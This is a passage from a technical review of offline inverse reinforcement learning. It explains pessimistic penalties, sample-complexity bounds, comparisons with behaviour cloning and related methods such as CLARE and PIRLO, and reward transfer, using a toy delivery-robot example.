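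Suppose the delivery robot's dataset has 100 episodes, in which the robot took the quick action at the depot ten times and was careful everywhere else. An expert who is always careful gives the feedback. The quick action led to the alley nine times and to the road once, so the learner estimates that it leads to the alley with probability 0.9. The true probability is 0.8.

### The penalty

For each step, state and action, the learner subtracts

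$$b_h(s,a)=C\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_h(s,a)}{n}}+\frac{HL}{n}+\frac{\epsilon}{H}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}\Big),\;H\right\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials of the action (or 1 if there are none), $C$ is a constant that Zhao and colleagues leave unspecified, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's target tolerance. The term $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_h(s,a)$ is the variance of $V_{h+1}$ at the next state under the estimated transitions. The factor $L$ is $\log\mathcal N\cdot\log(HSA/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability and $\mathcal N$ measures how many different functions $V$ the set $\Theta$ contains.

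The formula comes from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average by using its variance. Each term covers a different source of error:

- The square-root term covers ordinary sampling noise. It vanishes if the action always leads to states with the same $V$.
- The term $HL/n$ is there because the variance is also an estimate. Ten trials may miss a rare outcome altogether, and the variance then looks too small.
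- The term with $\epsilon/H$ covers rounding. The proof checks a finite grid of functions, and every $V$ in $\Theta$ is within $\epsilon/H$ of some function on the grid. $\mathcal N$ is the size of the grid.
- The cap at $H$ applies because $V$ never exceeds $H$ in size, so the error in its average can't exceed a fixed multiple of $H$.

If $\Theta$ contains a single pair, the grid has one function, so $\log\mathcal N$ is zero and the penalty as printed almost disappears. That can't be intended, since there is still sampling noise with one function. The proof for the online algorithm assumes that $\log\mathcal N$ is at least 1, and the offline formula needs the same assumption.

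### Why the learned reward stays below the exact one

The learned reward is the reward mapping with both estimates filled in, minus the penalty:

$$\hat r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\hat{\mathbb E}\big[V_{h+1}\mid s,a\big]-A_h(s,a)\,\hat{\mathbf 1}_h(s,a)-b_h(s,a),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf 1}_h(s,a)$ is 1 if the feedback has not confirmed the action and 0 if it has. Subtracting the exact reward for the same pair gives

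$$\hat r_h-r_h=-A_h\big(\hat{\mathbf 1}_h-\mathbf 1_h\big)-\big(\hat{\mathbb E}-\mathbb E\big)\big[V_{h+1}\big]-b_h.$$

The feedback never confirms an action that the expert does not take, so the learner can miss an expert action but cannot wrongly add one, and $\hat{\mathbf 1}_h-\mathbf 1_h$ is 0 or 1. When the learner misses one, it subtracts $A_h$ where it should subtract nothing, which only lowers the learned reward. Only the transition error in the middle term could still break monotonicity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalty is at least as large as this error for all entries and all pairs simultaneously, so monotonicity holds.

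So the penalty only has to cover the transition error. Zhao and colleagues say in their main text that it also covers the charge for missed expert actions, but the formula does not contain $A$. When actions are sampled, the recorded policy may have tried an action many times before the expert names it. The penalty is then small, while the mistaken charge is still the full $A$. The proof in their appendix uses only the transition error, so the result is unaffected.

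The argument depends on truthful feedback. If a single wrong answer confirms the quick action at the depot, the learner drops the charge for it, and the learned reward may be too high by almost $A$. A larger dataset makes this worse, because it shrinks the penalty and gives the expert more chances to answer wrongly.

The table below applies the method to the robot, with the original $V$ (0.8 at the depot, 0.8 on the road, 0.4 in the alley) and $A=0.5$ for every quick action. It uses $\delta=0.05$, $C=1$ and $\log\mathcal N=1$, and leaves out the rounding term, which is unnecessary for a single pair.

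| State and action | Trials | Exact reward | Estimate | Penalty | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot, careful | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| depot, quick | 10 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 1.18 | −1.32 |
| road, careful | 91 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| road, quick | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | −1.7 |
| alley, careful | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| alley, quick | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −2.1 |

One estimate is too high by 0.04, and its penalty is about thirty times as large as it needed to be. Nearly all of that penalty comes from the $HL/n$ term. The always-careful policy has a learned value of 0.56 and an exact value of 0.8, so an exact planner is guaranteed to lose at most 0.24. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, this bound falls to 0.0024, because careful actions have deterministic outcomes and only the $1/n$ term remains. For actions with random outcomes, the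 square-root term eventually dominates, and a hundredfold increase in data reduces that term only tenfold.

### How many episodes the guarantee needs

For any comparison policy $\pi$, Zhao and colleagues prove that the learned rewards are monotone and have a value difference of at most $\epsilon$ on $\pi$, for every pair in $\Theta$, once the number of episodes is of order

$$SC^\star\left(\frac{H^4\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2\eta}{\epsilon}\right).$$

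This leaves out constants and logarithms of $H$, $S$, $A$ and $1/\delta$. Here $S$ is the number of states and $C^\star$ measures how well the data cover $\pi$. The number $\eta$ is zero for yes-or-no answers and $1/\Delta$ for sampled actions, where $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert takes any action.

The coverage measure here averages the ratios of visit frequencies, summing over all entries and dividing by $HS$, while the earlier definition takes the worst case. For the always-careful policy and the dataset above, the sum is $1/0.9+1/0.92$, so the average is 0.37, compared with 1.11 under the earlier definition.

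The main term follows from the square-root part of the penalty. Write $\mu_h$ for the visit frequencies in the data. An entry has about $K\mu_h$ trials, and the variance of $V$ is at most $H^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected penalty along the path of $\pi$ is at most about

$$\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi\sqrt{\frac{H^2L}{K\mu_h}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{H^2L}{K}}\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi}{\mu_h}}\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{H^4SC^\star L}{K}}.$$

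Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives the main term.

If the comparison policy is the expert's and every exact reward lies between −1 and 1, one factor of $H$ disappears. The next-state variances along the expert's path add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Bounding the $H$ variances one by one would give $H^3$. The requirement becomes

$$SC^\star\left(\frac{H^3\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2A+H^3\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon}\right),$$

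where $A$ in the second term is the number of actions. For full recordings of the expert, Zhao and colleagues set $C^\star=1$, which gives a main term of $H^3S\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$. Under their averaged definition this is right for an expert with one action per state. An expert who uses two actions in every state it can reach may have $C^\star=2$ even on its own recordings.

The number of expert episodes needed depends heavily on the size of $\Theta$. For one pair, $\log\mathcal N$ counts as 1. For all pairs, it is about $S$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the main term grows like $S^2$. In a gridworld with 64 squares, 20 steps and a tolerance of 2 (a tenth of the highest possible total), expert recordings must contain 128,000 episodes for one pair and about 8.2 million for all pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the tolerance to 1 quadruples these numbers, although the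 lower-order term only doubles.

The minimum probability $\Delta$ matters because rare actions can take many samples to appear. If the expert takes an action one time in a hundred, 100 samples from that state miss it with probability 0.37. The learner penalizes the action until it appears. The minimum-probability assumption is unnecessary when the comparison policy is the expert's own, because an action the expert rarely takes contributes little to that policy's value. An action with probability $p$ adds at most $A\,p(1-p)^n$ to the average undervaluation after $n$ samples, and this never exceeds $A/(en)$, or $0.0037A$ for 100 samples.

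Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting, because apart from $\log\mathcal N$ the rate resembles the one for offline planning with recorded rewards. Their conclusion is fair for a learner who has chosen a few pairs, but the rate has an extra factor of about $S$ if the learner wants every feasible reward.

### Lower bounds and the gaps that remain

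For the set of all pairs, Zhao and colleagues prove that any offline algorithm needs at least order $H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$ episodes to reach tolerance $\epsilon$ in the worst case. Their algorithm needs order $H^4S^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$, which is larger by a factor of $H^2$ if there are at least as many actions as states, and by $H^2S/A$ if there are fewer, as in most problems. In the gridworld, with four actions, the gap is a factor of 6,400. Zhao and colleagues attribute the $\min\{S,A\}$ to technicalities in their construction and leave open whether $S$ can replace it.

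The hard problems contain an action that leads to one of $S$ end states with nearly equal probabilities. Each probability is above or below $1/S$ by a relative amount proportional to $\epsilon/H$, and the learner doesn't know which are above and which are below. Finding out takes on the order of $SH^2/\epsilon^2$ trials of the action. The recorded policy tries the action about once every $C^\star\min\{S,A\}$ episodes, and multiplying these two numbers gives the bound.

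The proof uses a pair with $A=0$ to show that a learner who misses the pattern has a large error. But every policy is optimal under such a reward, so a planner cannot lose anything under it. The lower bound therefore measures how much data is needed to estimate the whole formula, and does not show that finding a good plan takes that much.

### Planning from the expert's recordings alone

The expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward, so it can serve as the comparison policy with $\bar\epsilon=0$. With enough expert episodes, a planner with tolerance $\epsilon'$ loses at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'$ under the exact version of whichever reward the learner picked. The planner needs no other demonstrations, but it must still find a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward.

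The penalties also keep this plan close to the expert's behavior. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions the data covers poorly, even where the true value might be high. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wu, Swamy and colleagues define pessimism as staying close to the expert's data distribution.

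The strength of the effect follows from the penalty formula. In pure expert recordings, an action that the expert never takes has no trials. Its estimated next value is 0 and its penalty is $CH$, so its learned reward is at least $(C-1)H$ below the exact one. The expert's learned value is within $\epsilon$ of the highest exact value, and the plan's learned value is at most $\epsilon'$ below the expert's. The plan can therefore take at most

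$$\frac{\epsilon+\epsilon'}{(C-1)H}$$

non-expert actions per episode on average. This holds even for $A=0$, where the exact reward gives the planner no reason to prefer the expert's actions.

With $C=2$, the limit on non-expert actions is $(\epsilon+\epsilon')/H$. Each such action loses at most $2H$ under the expert's own reward, so the total loss under that reward is at most $2(\epsilon+\epsilon')$. The learner never identifies the expert's own reward, but its plan is nearly optimal for that reward because it takes nearly the same actions as the expert. This guarantee doesn't require a lower bound on the disadvantages.

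### Whether copying needs less data

If the result is nearly a copy of the expert, copying the expert directly may take less work. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed a learner that repeats the expert's action in every recorded state and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner's expected loss after $N$ episodes is at most of order $SH^2/N$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ is the episode length. If the expert randomises, the bound grows only by a factor of $\log N$.

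At each step, the average probability that the expert reaches a state missing from the recordings is of order $S/N$. Over an episode, the chance of reaching such a state is therefore of order $SH/N$. One wrong action there can reduce the total reward by up to $H$, so the expected loss is at most of order $SH^2/N$. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert during the $N$ episodes.

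Copying thus needs on the order of $SH^2/\epsilon$ episodes to reach a loss of $\epsilon$. Reward Learning with Pessimism needs on the order of $SH^3/\epsilon^2$ for a single pair, a factor of $H/\epsilon$ more. In the gridworld, these expressions give 12,800 and 128,000 episodes for $\epsilon = 2$, and 128,000 and 12.8 million for $\epsilon = 0.2$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later gave a stronger guarantee for copying in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to give the recorded actions a high probability. Suppose the expert uses one action per state and belongs to a known finite class $\Pi$ of policies, and total rewards lie between 0 and $R$. After $n$ episodes, the learned policy's expected total reward is below the expert's by at most order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, with no further dependence on the horizon.

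This agrees with the quadratic rate of Rajaraman and colleagues. There are $A^{HS}$ deterministic tabular policies with a separate rule for every step, so $\log|\Pi|=HS\log A$, and with $R=H$ the loss is again of order $SH^2/n$ apart from the logarithm. If the expert uses the same rule at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is only $S\log A$ and the loss grows linearly with $H$. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss relative to the total reward did not grow with episode length. But they proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert randomises.

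Reward learning needs extra data mostly to estimate transitions, which matter only if $V$ varies between states. Suppose the learner sets $V=0$ and $A=1$, so that every action the expert has not confirmed gets a reward of −1. The formula then no longer depends on transition probabilities, and no penalty is necessary. If the expert is deterministic, a state that it visits with probability $p$ at some step adds $p(1-p)^K$ to the average undervaluation. This contribution is at most $1/(eK)$, so the total over all steps and states is at most $HS/(eK)$. For an exact planner and rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound for a floor of 1 multiplies this total by $H$, so the average loss under the expert's own reward is at most $H^2S/(eK)$, the same rate as copying.

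This planner knows the true transitions, and a learner with that knowledge can do slightly better. When the expert is deterministic, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues has a loss of at most order $SH^{3/2}/N$. The algorithm copies the expert in recorded states. In other states, it chooses actions so that the states it visits match those in the demonstrations.

If the only aim is to repeat the expert's behaviour in the same environment, copying is therefore the better choice on these bounds. The reason to learn a reward is to reuse it. Zhao and colleagues point out that learned rewards can transfer to other environments, where a copied policy may no longer make sense. The planner can also use the reward to compare alternatives when the expert's route is closed.

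This advantage is limited because the demonstrations show only which actions the expert took. The learner chooses $V$ and $A$, and these choices largely determine what gets a higher reward away from the expert's path. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) also reports an intrinsic limitation of offline reward learning when the only data are samples from the expert.

### Exploring before learning the reward

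Reward Learning with Exploration removes the dependence on someone else's data. The learner acts in the environment and receives expert feedback as it goes. It works in four stages:

1. It explores without any reward, using a method by Li and colleagues (2023). Working forwards through the steps, it runs $N$ episodes at each one to estimate how often different policies would reach each state. It then chooses a random mixture of policies that visits every reachable state and action reasonably often.
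2. It runs this mixture for $K$ episodes and collects the expert's feedback.
3. It discards some of the data. For each entry, the exploration stage gives a number of trials that the new data will almost certainly contain, and the learner keeps only that many. This subsampling serves mainly to simplify the proof.
4. It runs Reward Learning with Pessimism on the remaining data.

To choose the mixture, the learner maximises a sum of logarithms of visit frequencies. A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so neglecting any reachable entry is costly. The resulting data cover every policy about as well as a dataset with an average coverage number equal to the number of actions. Substituting $A$ for $C^\star$ in the offline result gives the main term of the online one, and the learned rewards are monotone and within $\epsilon$ on all policies after order

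$$SA\left(\frac{H^4\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2\eta}{\epsilon}\right)$$

episodes, with exploration included.

The formula doesn't show the very large minimum number of episodes. The theorem applies only to tolerances below $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, which is about $4\times10^{-8}$ for the two-step robot. At larger tolerances, the exploration stage can take more episodes than the rest. The proof requires $N$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{H^9S^7A^7K}$ and at most $HK$, which is possible only if $K$ is at least of order $(HSA)^7$. Ignoring constants, that is 36 million episodes for this robot, with its three states and two actions, whatever the tolerance. The theorem shows that the number of episodes grows polynomially, but it isn't useful for deciding how long a real learner should explore.

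For the set of all pairs, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$. The main term of the upper bound is $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$, so the gap is a factor of $H$ when there are at least as many actions as states, and $HS/A$ otherwise. For the gridworld, the gap is a factor of 320, much smaller than the offline gap. The hard problems again use a reward with $A=0$.

### What accuracy on every policy adds

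Once monotonicity holds, accuracy on policies other than the expert's lets the learner evaluate policies besides the plan, because the learned value of any policy is then at most $\epsilon$ below its exact value and never above it. This accuracy doesn't improve the bound of $\epsilon+\epsilon'$.

That helps when a rule restricts the planner to a set of permitted policies that excludes the expert's. With the best permitted policy as the reference, the same proof shows that the plan is at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'$ worse than that policy. An offline learner has this guarantee only if the data happen to cover the best permitted policy.

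If roadworks rule out the careful action at the depot, for example, the robot's best remaining policy is to be quick there and careful afterwards. That policy's value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 under the exact reward for the chosen pair, but −1.84 under the learned reward in the table. The offline guarantee therefore allows a loss of 2.14, although no permitted policy can lose more than 0.5. The planner would still choose correctly, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

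### Beyond tables

Zhao and colleagues prove their results only for environments small enough to represent in a table, and they report no experiments. They leave empirical tests open, as well as function approximation, which replaces the table with a model that generalises between states. *Offline Inverse RL* also leaves environments too large for a table to future work. Part of the difficulty is fundamental because, as Lazzati and colleagues note, no efficient algorithm can learn the whole feasible set of a large process without structural assumptions.

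The transition estimate is the easier part to extend. For a fixed $V$, predicting the average of $V$ at the next state from the current state and action is a regression problem. In a linear decision process that average is a linear function of the features, so the penalty of Jin and colleagues can bound the error in estimating it.

For more general models, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a method for data with recorded rewards. The learner keeps every candidate value function that fits the data well and scores a policy by the lowest value any of them gives. As long as the true value function is among the candidates, the score never exceeds the policy's true value. That would be enough for the fourth bracket in the proof of the proposition, which concerns the planned policy's value, not individual rewards. The score of a good comparison policy is close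 to its true value only under the further assumption that a one-step value update for that policy turns any function in the model class into another function in the class.

Learning which actions belong to the expert is harder. In the tabular case, the learner memorises confirmed actions, and all its mistakes lower the reward. In a large state space, most states appear at most once, so a learner that only memorises would lower the expert's reward almost everywhere and violate condition (a). A learner that generalises from similar states may mistake another action for the expert's, which raises the learned reward by up to $A$ and violates condition (b). The penalty would then have to cover classification errors as well as transition errors.

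Kim and colleagues propose an offline algorithm with function approximation and test it on a gridworld and on fine-tuning a language model. Their theory covers several imperfect demonstrators and includes a result about the size of the feasible set, called monotonic shrinkage. A reward estimated from a smaller feasible set may still exceed the true one.

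## Other cautious ways to learn from demonstrations, and how they performed

Reward Learning with Pessimism lowers each entry of the reward by its uncertainty. Other methods build caution into a learned model of the environment, the set of rewards they accept, or the search for a policy. Several were tested in experiments, but none of the experiments below compares the learned reward with the true one entry by entry, as a test of monotonicity would.

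### Lowering rewards where the model is unreliable

The most similar method, *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), also changes the reward values. *CLARE* alternates between updating a reward and updating a policy inside a model learned from recorded data. Each reward update raises the reward on the expert's states and actions, and on other recorded data where the model is accurate. It lowers the reward wherever the current policy goes inside the model. If an action looks good only because the model is wrong about it, its reward falls once the policy starts to take it.

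This does not ensure monotonicity, because the size of the reduction depends on how often the policy visits an entry, not on the true reward. Their formula implies that the raising and lowering cancel if the policy's visits match the target data exactly. With a term that penalises large rewards, the best reward is then zero everywhere. A bonus for random behaviour normally prevents an exact match, so some reward remains.

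Their guarantee limits how far the policy's discounted average reward per step can fall below the expert's. The bound is the sum of three terms: the model's average error multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, a term for how much the policy's visits differ from the expert's recorded visits, and a term for sampling error. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so a model error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound, when the gap can never exceed 2.

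The experiments used simulated robots and D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data. The table shows average scores when the learner had 10,000 steps of expert data and nothing else. IQ-Learn is an earlier method that represents the reward and the policy through a single value function. The last column shows a baseline that combines a standard reward update with a cautious planner.

| Robot | Recorded expert | CLARE | Behaviour cloning | IQ-Learn | Cautious planner only |
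|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,445 | 23 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 | 35 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 375 | 48 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 | −0.4 |

CLARE had the highest score in eleven of twelve comparisons, including those that mixed expert data with worse data. When half the data came from random behaviour, it scored between 1,114 and 2,874, while behaviour cloning never scored above 110. Scores rose when Yue and colleagues trusted the model less, though the best setting varied between tasks.

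They then used a finished reward to train a new learner in the simulated environment itself, and training was steadier than with the true reward. This is close to planning with a finished reward, where McKinney and colleagues had found failures, but it is still a test of performance.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, estimate a model of the transitions and base the penalty on that model instead, penalising each state and action where it is uncertain. They then look for the reward that best explains the expert's recorded actions, assuming the expert maximises reward minus penalty with some randomness.

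Because the penalty is not part of the learned reward, the reward may be wrong when used without it. Suppose an expert picks the first of two actions nine times in ten. Under the model of behaviour, the first action's penalised reward must then be $\ln 9\approx2.2$ higher than the second's. If the second action has a penalty of 3 and the first has none, the fitted reward is 0.8 higher for the second action, because the penalty is larger than the required difference of 2.2. A planner that uses this reward without the penalty wrongly chooses the second action.

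Their guarantee is that, with enough recorded transitions for every state and action the expert visits, the learned reward gives the demonstrations almost as high a likelihood as any reward of the assumed form. As with pessimism, the data need to cover only the part of the environment the expert visits. But a high likelihood does not by itself bound the loss of a policy planned with the reward.

Zeng and colleagues tested performance in two ways. On MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for the robots in the table, they report that their method scored much higher than the leading offline methods of the time, especially when there were few demonstrations. They also reused learned rewards with other datasets.

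### Accepting a set of rewards

*Offline Inverse RL* introduces PIRLO, an algorithm that returns two sets of rewards. With high probability, the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains every feasible reward. The paper calls this property inclusion monotonicity. An empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards would satisfy it trivially, so the paper also proves that both sets approach the best ones the data could ever support.

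PIRLO starts from a confidence set of transition models. For actions in the data, it keeps only models whose probabilities are close to the observed frequencies, with a tolerance that shrinks as trials accumulate. For untried actions, it allows any probabilities. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every model in the confidence set, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. If the confidence set contains the true model, then every reward in the inner set makes the expert optimal under the true model, and every reward that does so is in the outer set.

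Checking this exactly is hard, so the algorithm uses a simpler test that compares the lowest possible value of the expert's action with the highest possible value of each alternative. The two values may come from different models. The simpler test makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, so the inclusions still hold.

Suppose the delivery robot's data put the probability that the quick action at the depot leads to the alley between 0.7 and 1. The careful action is worth 0.8. Three candidate rewards then have different results:

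- Under the original rewards, the quick action is worth at most 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. These rewards belong to the inner set.
- If being quick in the alley earns 1, the quick action at the depot is worth at least 0.94. This reward is outside both sets.
- If the original rewards gain 0.3 for the quick action at the depot, that action is worth between 0.7 and 0.82. This reward belongs only to the outer set, although it is in fact feasible.

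Inclusion monotonicity doesn't keep a learned reward below the true one. If a reward is in the inner set, so is 100 times that reward, because the expert stays optimal. The zero reward is also in the set, so membership doesn't make a reward safe to plan with. The inner set's advantage is that its rewards make the expert exactly optimal, while a penalised reward may make the expert only nearly optimal.

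Using confidence sets requires more data. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the horizon, compared with the fourth power for the same method without them.

The inner set is also very restricted if the data contain only a deterministic expert's demonstrations. In any state the expert visits, an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's action. The expert would then be optimal only if its action earned at least as much immediate reward as the untried one. Every reward in the inner set must therefore give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any untried action in that state. The paper notes that this brings reward learning closer to behaviour cloning.

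The paper's experiment checked hand-written rewards against recordings of ten people in a driving simulator. A reward for doing whatever the driver did was in both sets for all ten. A reward that penalised lane changes and blocked lanes was in the outer set for six drivers and in the inner set for none. Its negative was in neither set for any driver. No planner used any of these rewards, so the experiment tested only feasibility.

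*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the set of rewards it accepts by linear inequalities, which is possible because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The set is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and a linear program can search it quickly. For example, a learner can choose the reward under which the expert beats a uniformly random policy by the widest margin. This normally rules out the zero reward.

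They point out that the average of two penalised rewards may lie outside the set, because the penalty is a nonlinear function of $V$. That makes the set harder to search, but averaging does not weaken the guarantee. The exact reward mapping is linear in $(V,A)$, so the average of two exact rewards is the exact reward for the average pair. If two learned rewards are each below their exact versions and undervalue the expert by at most $\epsilon$, the same is true of their average.

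They state that with $N$ recorded episodes, any accepted reward makes the expert optimal up to an error of order $\sqrt{SA/N}$, plus a term that vanishes for long recordings, but the proof works only for comparison policies that stay among the states and actions the expert visits. State-action pairs missing from the data get a reward of 0, which is not a cautious default. For example, a reward could give −1 to careful driving on the road and 0 to everything else. If the expert always drives carefully, the recordings contain no alternative, so this reward is accepted given enough data and a little slack. A planner then drives quickly on the road and earns 0, while the expert earns −1. Choosing the reward with the widest margin over a random policy avoids this case.

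In tests on random environments with ten states and two actions, their method generally recovered the optimal behaviour more accurately than Zeng and colleagues' method. The tests measured accuracy by differences in visit frequencies, which can overstate how much reward is lost. The two actions earned 1 and 0.9 in every state, so always choosing the wrong one would lose only a tenth of the total reward.

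### Keeping the policy search near the expert

Wu and colleagues make the policy search cautious. Like most methods, theirs alternates between updating a reward and updating a policy, but it updates the policy with an offline algorithm, which gives low values to actions outside its data. The data start with the expert's recordings and grow as the learner acts in the environment.

The motivating example is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step and the expert always goes left. With 20 steps there are about a million end points, and a reward learned early on may wrongly give a bonus to any of them. An ordinary learner may have to search the whole tree, while a pessimistic one goes left because it gives the untried right turn the lowest possible value.

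They argue that a pessimistic reward would not be enough, because the learner would still have to visit each branch to find out that its reward is low. This argument applies to a learner that explores by trial and error. A planner that already has the reward and the transitions can compute the low values without visiting the branches.

The experiments measured how many training rounds it took to reach 90% of the expert's performance and stay there for five rounds. The baseline, a standard algorithm with the expert's data in its memory, needed 148 rounds on Hopper, 92 on Half-Cheetah, 597 on Walker2d and 113 on Ant. With conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm, these numbers fell to 99, 48, 107 and 52. Including three other offline algorithms, fourteen of the sixteen combinations of algorithm and task beat the baseline, and both exceptions were on Half-Cheetah. Each result averages only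 three or four runs.

In a maze that is hard to explore, their method reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 21% for the baseline. The cautious planner that Yue and colleagues tested failed almost completely, but it could not collect new data. All of these results concern speed and final performance.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the expert may be the wrong aim when the learner can't do what the expert does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*. For example, a robot whose joints differ from a human demonstrator's may have no policy that matches the human's. Some methods reduce exploration by starting practice episodes from states in the demonstrations, but this practice is wasted if the robot can never reach those states by itself.

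Without further assumptions, no method can handle this efficiently. The paper cites a lower bound under which the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as $2^H$. Its positive result depends on a number $\epsilon_\Pi$, which measures how much the learner's limited set of policies restricts improvement in the states the expert visits, for the worst possible reward. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the loss is at most $H\epsilon_\Pi$. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is below 1, but $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$.

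They recommend starting practice from states that the best achievable policy visits. In terms of the two conditions, that policy replaces the expert's as the reference, and the data must cover it. Of the methods that practice in the environment, only this one succeeded when a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze. It had an advantage in the main experiments because its starting states came from the best achievable policy, which a learner would not normally have. These tests, too, measured only performance.

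### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

When the planner is pessimistic, good performance may be weak evidence that the reward is right. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms produce good and safe policies even when the reward labels are all set to zero or all have their signs reversed.

This happens for the same reason that Reward Learning with Pessimism stays near the expert even when $A=0$. Policies that leave the data are rated poorly whatever the labels are. If the data come from competent behaviour, most policies that stay within the data are competent too.

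Suppose the robot's dataset contains only careful driving, with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that careful driving on the road earns −0.8. If the planner assigns −2 to any unrecorded action, it still drives carefully at both steps and loses nothing under the true reward. If the dataset also contains many quick drives on the road, the planner chooses quick driving, which has a reversed reward of −0.5, and loses 0.3. The protection therefore depends on narrow data. Li proves that offline learning succeeds with wrong rewards under certain conditions on how the data are distributed.

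When a learned reward does well with an offline planner, the result should therefore be compared with that of the same planner given zero reward. Training a new policy online is a stronger test because online algorithms are sensitive to errors in the reward. This makes the retraining experiment by Yue and colleagues better evidence about the reward than their main scores.

### Bounding the loss of a finished policy

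A Bayesian learner can leave the reward unconstrained and bound the loss of a policy after planning. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum proposed such bounds in 2018. The learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards and a model of how the expert chooses actions, then updates the distribution with the demonstrations. It draws many rewards from the updated distribution, computes the policy's suboptimality under each, and reports a high percentile of those values.

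If a policy loses 0.05 under 90 of 100 sampled rewards, 0.2 under 8 and 0.6 under 2, its 95% bound is 0.2. The bound needs no condition on actions the policy never takes, except where they affect the best achievable value. But it depends on the prior, the model of the expert and the scale of the sampled rewards.

Risk-averse planners use the sampled rewards while choosing the policy. Suppose there is a single decision between two actions. The first earns 0.8 under all 20 sampled rewards, and the second earns 0.9 under 19 of them and −1 under the other. The second has the higher average, 0.805, but a planner that compares worst cases chooses the first.

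If the true reward is among the samples, a policy's worst-case score never exceeds its true value, as with the lowest-value scores for large state spaces. But the samples can easily miss a rare reward. If only one reward in a hundred made the second action that bad, 82% of draws of 20 samples would include no such reward, and the planner would take the second action.

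## Using the learned reward in a different environment

A learned reward is most useful when copying the demonstrated behaviour no longer works. In this setting, the demonstrations come from a source environment, and the planner works in a target environment with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities.

Monotonicity still holds in the target environment because it depends only on an entry-by-entry comparison of two reward tables, not on transition probabilities. The learner has to establish the value difference again, because that difference is averaged over the states a policy visits, and the same policy may visit different states in the target environment.

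### Coverage across environments

Suppose we swap the exits of the delivery robot's depot, so that the careful action leads to the alley and the quick action leads to the road. The rewards stay the same. A copy of the always-careful expert now earns 0.4, while a planner with the true rewards takes the quick action at the depot and the careful action on the road, and earns 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues measure how well source data cover such a policy by a ratio of visit frequencies, which they call weak transferability:

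$$C^{\mathsf{wtran}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{P',\pi'}(s,a)}{d_h^{P,\pi}(s,a)}.$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy of interest under the target's transition probabilities $P'$, and $\pi$ is the recorded policy under the source's probabilities $P$. If the recorded robot took the quick action at the depot one time in ten and was careful everywhere else, the largest ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. If the recordings include only the always-careful expert, the ratio is infinite.

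A second number, the transferability $C^{\mathsf{tran}}$, is the lowest ratio that any source policy can achieve. A robot that takes the quick action at the depot five times in nine also drives carefully on the road five times in nine, so $C^{\mathsf{tran}}=1.8$. This number matters when the learner can explore the source and isn't limited to someone else's recordings.

Reward Learning with Pessimism meets both conditions in the target, for every pair $(V,A)$ in the chosen set, after order

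$$SA\,C^{\mathsf{wtran}}\left(\frac{H^4\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2\eta}{\epsilon}\right)$$

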